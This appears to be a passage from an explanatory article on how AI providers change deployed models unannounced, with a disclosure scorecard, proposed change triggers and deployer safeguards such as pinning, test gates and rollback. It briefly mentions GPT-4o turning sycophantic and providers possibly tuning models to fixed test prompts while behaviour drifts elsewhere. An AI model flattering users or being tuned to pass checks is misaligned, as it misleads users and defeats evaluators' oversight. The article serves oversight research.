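| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Reports safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders link a served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

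To make that last link, an outsider needs an evaluation that names an exact snapshot, an API that offers the same snapshot, and a way to confirm that the provider is running it with the filters and system prompt it tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 does not meet the first requirement. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without stating which of the API's dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Anthropic is more specific, saying that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Even so, users have to trust Anthropic that the API is serving that snapshot.

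One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. Nobody therefore knows how closely two raters would agree, and differences of a point or two between companies mean little. The co-author's check also missed at least one error, as the paper gives the number of companies that document changes in behaviour as both three and four.

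The zeros are more reliable than the totals because, for every question on which all nine companies scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for even one counterexample. They measured only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may still keep careful records internally.

A stronger link is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a *content hash*, a code calculated from the model's files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A tester who records the hash can later request the same version. The tester still has to trust that Replicate is running the files the hash identifies, but the company could not secretly replace them without making a false statement.

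Outsiders can also run their own tests, such as the logprob checks that detect changes in some APIs, though contracts may discourage this. Cohere's terms explicitly ban benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall also count as restrictions. Counting these clauses may overstate the problem for academics, who are not building competitors. But in July 2025, Anthropic enforced such a clause by cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports said benchmarking was one of its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors, who would have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

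Regulators can find out more than the public can. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If it suspects a breach of the Act, it can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and appoint outside experts. It can also order a company to explain a system and preserve data about it. An inspector could compare the system a company tested with the one it serves. But inspectors look for breaches of the Act, and an undisclosed change to a chatbot's manner may not be one.

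### Three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in what the model refuses, or a dangerous ability it did not have before | Evaluate the model fully again |
| Behaviour | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
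| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful addition, because the provider has to disclose a change even if it believes the effect is small. It would have covered two of the three problems in Claude Code, the lower reasoning effort and the limit on reply length. It might not have covered the third, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because the bug was in ordinary program code, which is not on the list.

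A company also cannot disclose a change it does not know about. xAI restored Grok's old instructions by accident, and Anthropic took weeks to recognise its misrouted requests. The behaviour trigger has to catch such changes, and its threshold has to be set for each model, above that model's own run-to-run variation. In the earlier opinion survey, two runs of one version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 7.0% of questions. If a regulator had required new documentation whenever 5% of answers changed, that difference would have set off the trigger even though the model had not been updated.

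The proposal's thresholds are only illustrations, and nobody has yet tried the system on a real provider. Companies could also tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour drifted elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they expect this would only reduce the problem.

### What deployers can do for themselves

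Deployers can protect themselves without waiting for better laws, most simply by pinning a model snapshot. The provider then cannot move them to a new model by redirecting a general model name. But pinning may not cover the provider's filters, and the same model can behave differently at another host. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

Providers also eventually withdraw pinned models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A deployer can therefore keep using a model for longer by moving to another host, but it should repeat its tests there, because hosts may run the same model with different filters or numerical precision.

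Deployers can use the time gained to test the replacement. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that deployers write down what a model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and hold back any update that fails in any group. A coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, format every data file correctly and produce no security faults. Each group needs its own threshold because a new model can be better on average but worse at one essential task.

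In a small trial of the method, they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary chat website, running each prompt three to five times. Password and database functions stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured data files did not. Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information that the receiving program would not have been designed to receive.

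Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. If the model's code failed that test one time in five, a pass would be followed by a failure in 16% of pairs of runs (0.8 × 0.2). They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough. Under a rule that allows no formatting errors, for instance, a model that gets 1% of files wrong would still pass 50 runs in a row 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

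Such a gate can stop only updates that the deployer can refuse. If a provider changes the filters behind a pinned snapshot, the same tests can detect the change only after it has reached customers.

Gradual release limits the damage from serious faults that the tests miss, but it is a poor way to detect small ones. Suppose an update lowers the refund agent's approval rate for valid requests from 97% to 80%. If the shop sends the new version 5% of its 1,000 valid requests a week, the new version wrongly refuses about 10 customers in the first week instead of 200, and 10 refusals out of 50 are enough to raise the alarm. A fall to 96% would go unnoticed, because it adds only half a refusal a week to the expected 1.5.

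If something goes wrong, the deployer can roll back to the earlier version if it is still available. This has worked in real incidents. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic withdrew its harmful settings in Claude Code. But rolling back does not reverse decisions the faulty version has already made. The shop would still have to find the customers it refused and delete any notes the faulty version left in the agent's memory.

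### When should test results expire?

A deployer can also decide in advance when to stop relying on its test results. The shop might treat January's results as expired after six months, or sooner if it changes the model, prompt, tools or returns policy, or if its monitoring raises an alarm that repeated tests confirm. When the results expire, the agent would lose some authority until it passed the tests again. For example, it might have to refer every refund above $50 to a person.

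The AI Act already contains one expiry rule. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for regulated products. Those periods are long, given that DeepSeek put ten releases behind a single API name in nineteen months. Providers that assess themselves receive no such certificate.

Expiry conditions for agents are otherwise only proposals. Mirto and colleagues call for "evidence refresh" after deployment, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose a profile of each agent's behaviour, tied to one version, to guide how far to trust the agent. Neither has been shown to prevent failures. Research is also thin. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14 about whether test results stay valid over time. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the counts don't measure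 their quality.

### How much should providers disclose?

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. If a provider published the exact wording of a new filter against cyberattacks, attackers could study it for gaps. A system prompt may contain commercially valuable work. The evidence of a fault is often users' conversations, which the provider should not publish. Logging every change also takes effort, and Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist their triggers because of the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility.

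These reasons support withholding details, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that something changed. A provider could announce that it had altered a safety filter in its chatbot and API at 14:00 on 3 March, and that both might now refuse more questions about computer security. The notice would help attackers little, since they can already detect the change by retrying their old prompts, but a deployer would know to repeat its tests that afternoon. Secrecy also protects less than it used to, because outsiders can now monitor some APIs for changes very cheaply.

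Urgent fixes need different treatment from planned updates. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the harm. Requiring a full evaluation first would have kept the worse version running for longer. Users would have lost nothing under a rule that allowed the fix at once but required a notice within a day or two and full tests soon afterwards. Without a deadline for those tests, a company could avoid testing by calling any change urgent.

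Too many notices could be as unhelpful as none. A large provider may change something every day, and a small shop has nobody to read a long daily log. Only two of the nine companies on the Scorecard publish their change log in a form software can read. With such a feed, the shop's monitoring program could rerun the 200 test requests only when a notice mentioned the model or product the shop uses.

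As a sensible compromise, the provider could give a regulator or an independent auditor confidential access to the old and new prompts, the test results and the relevant logs, and publish only a short notice. The Omnibus already partly works this way. The AI Office can use information it collects from companies only to enforce the Act, and when it reaches a formal decision it must publish the main content while respecting confidential information. The public would still have to trust the auditor, but an auditor with access to the servers can check that the model a company tested is the one it serves, which no outsider can currently do for any of the nine companies.
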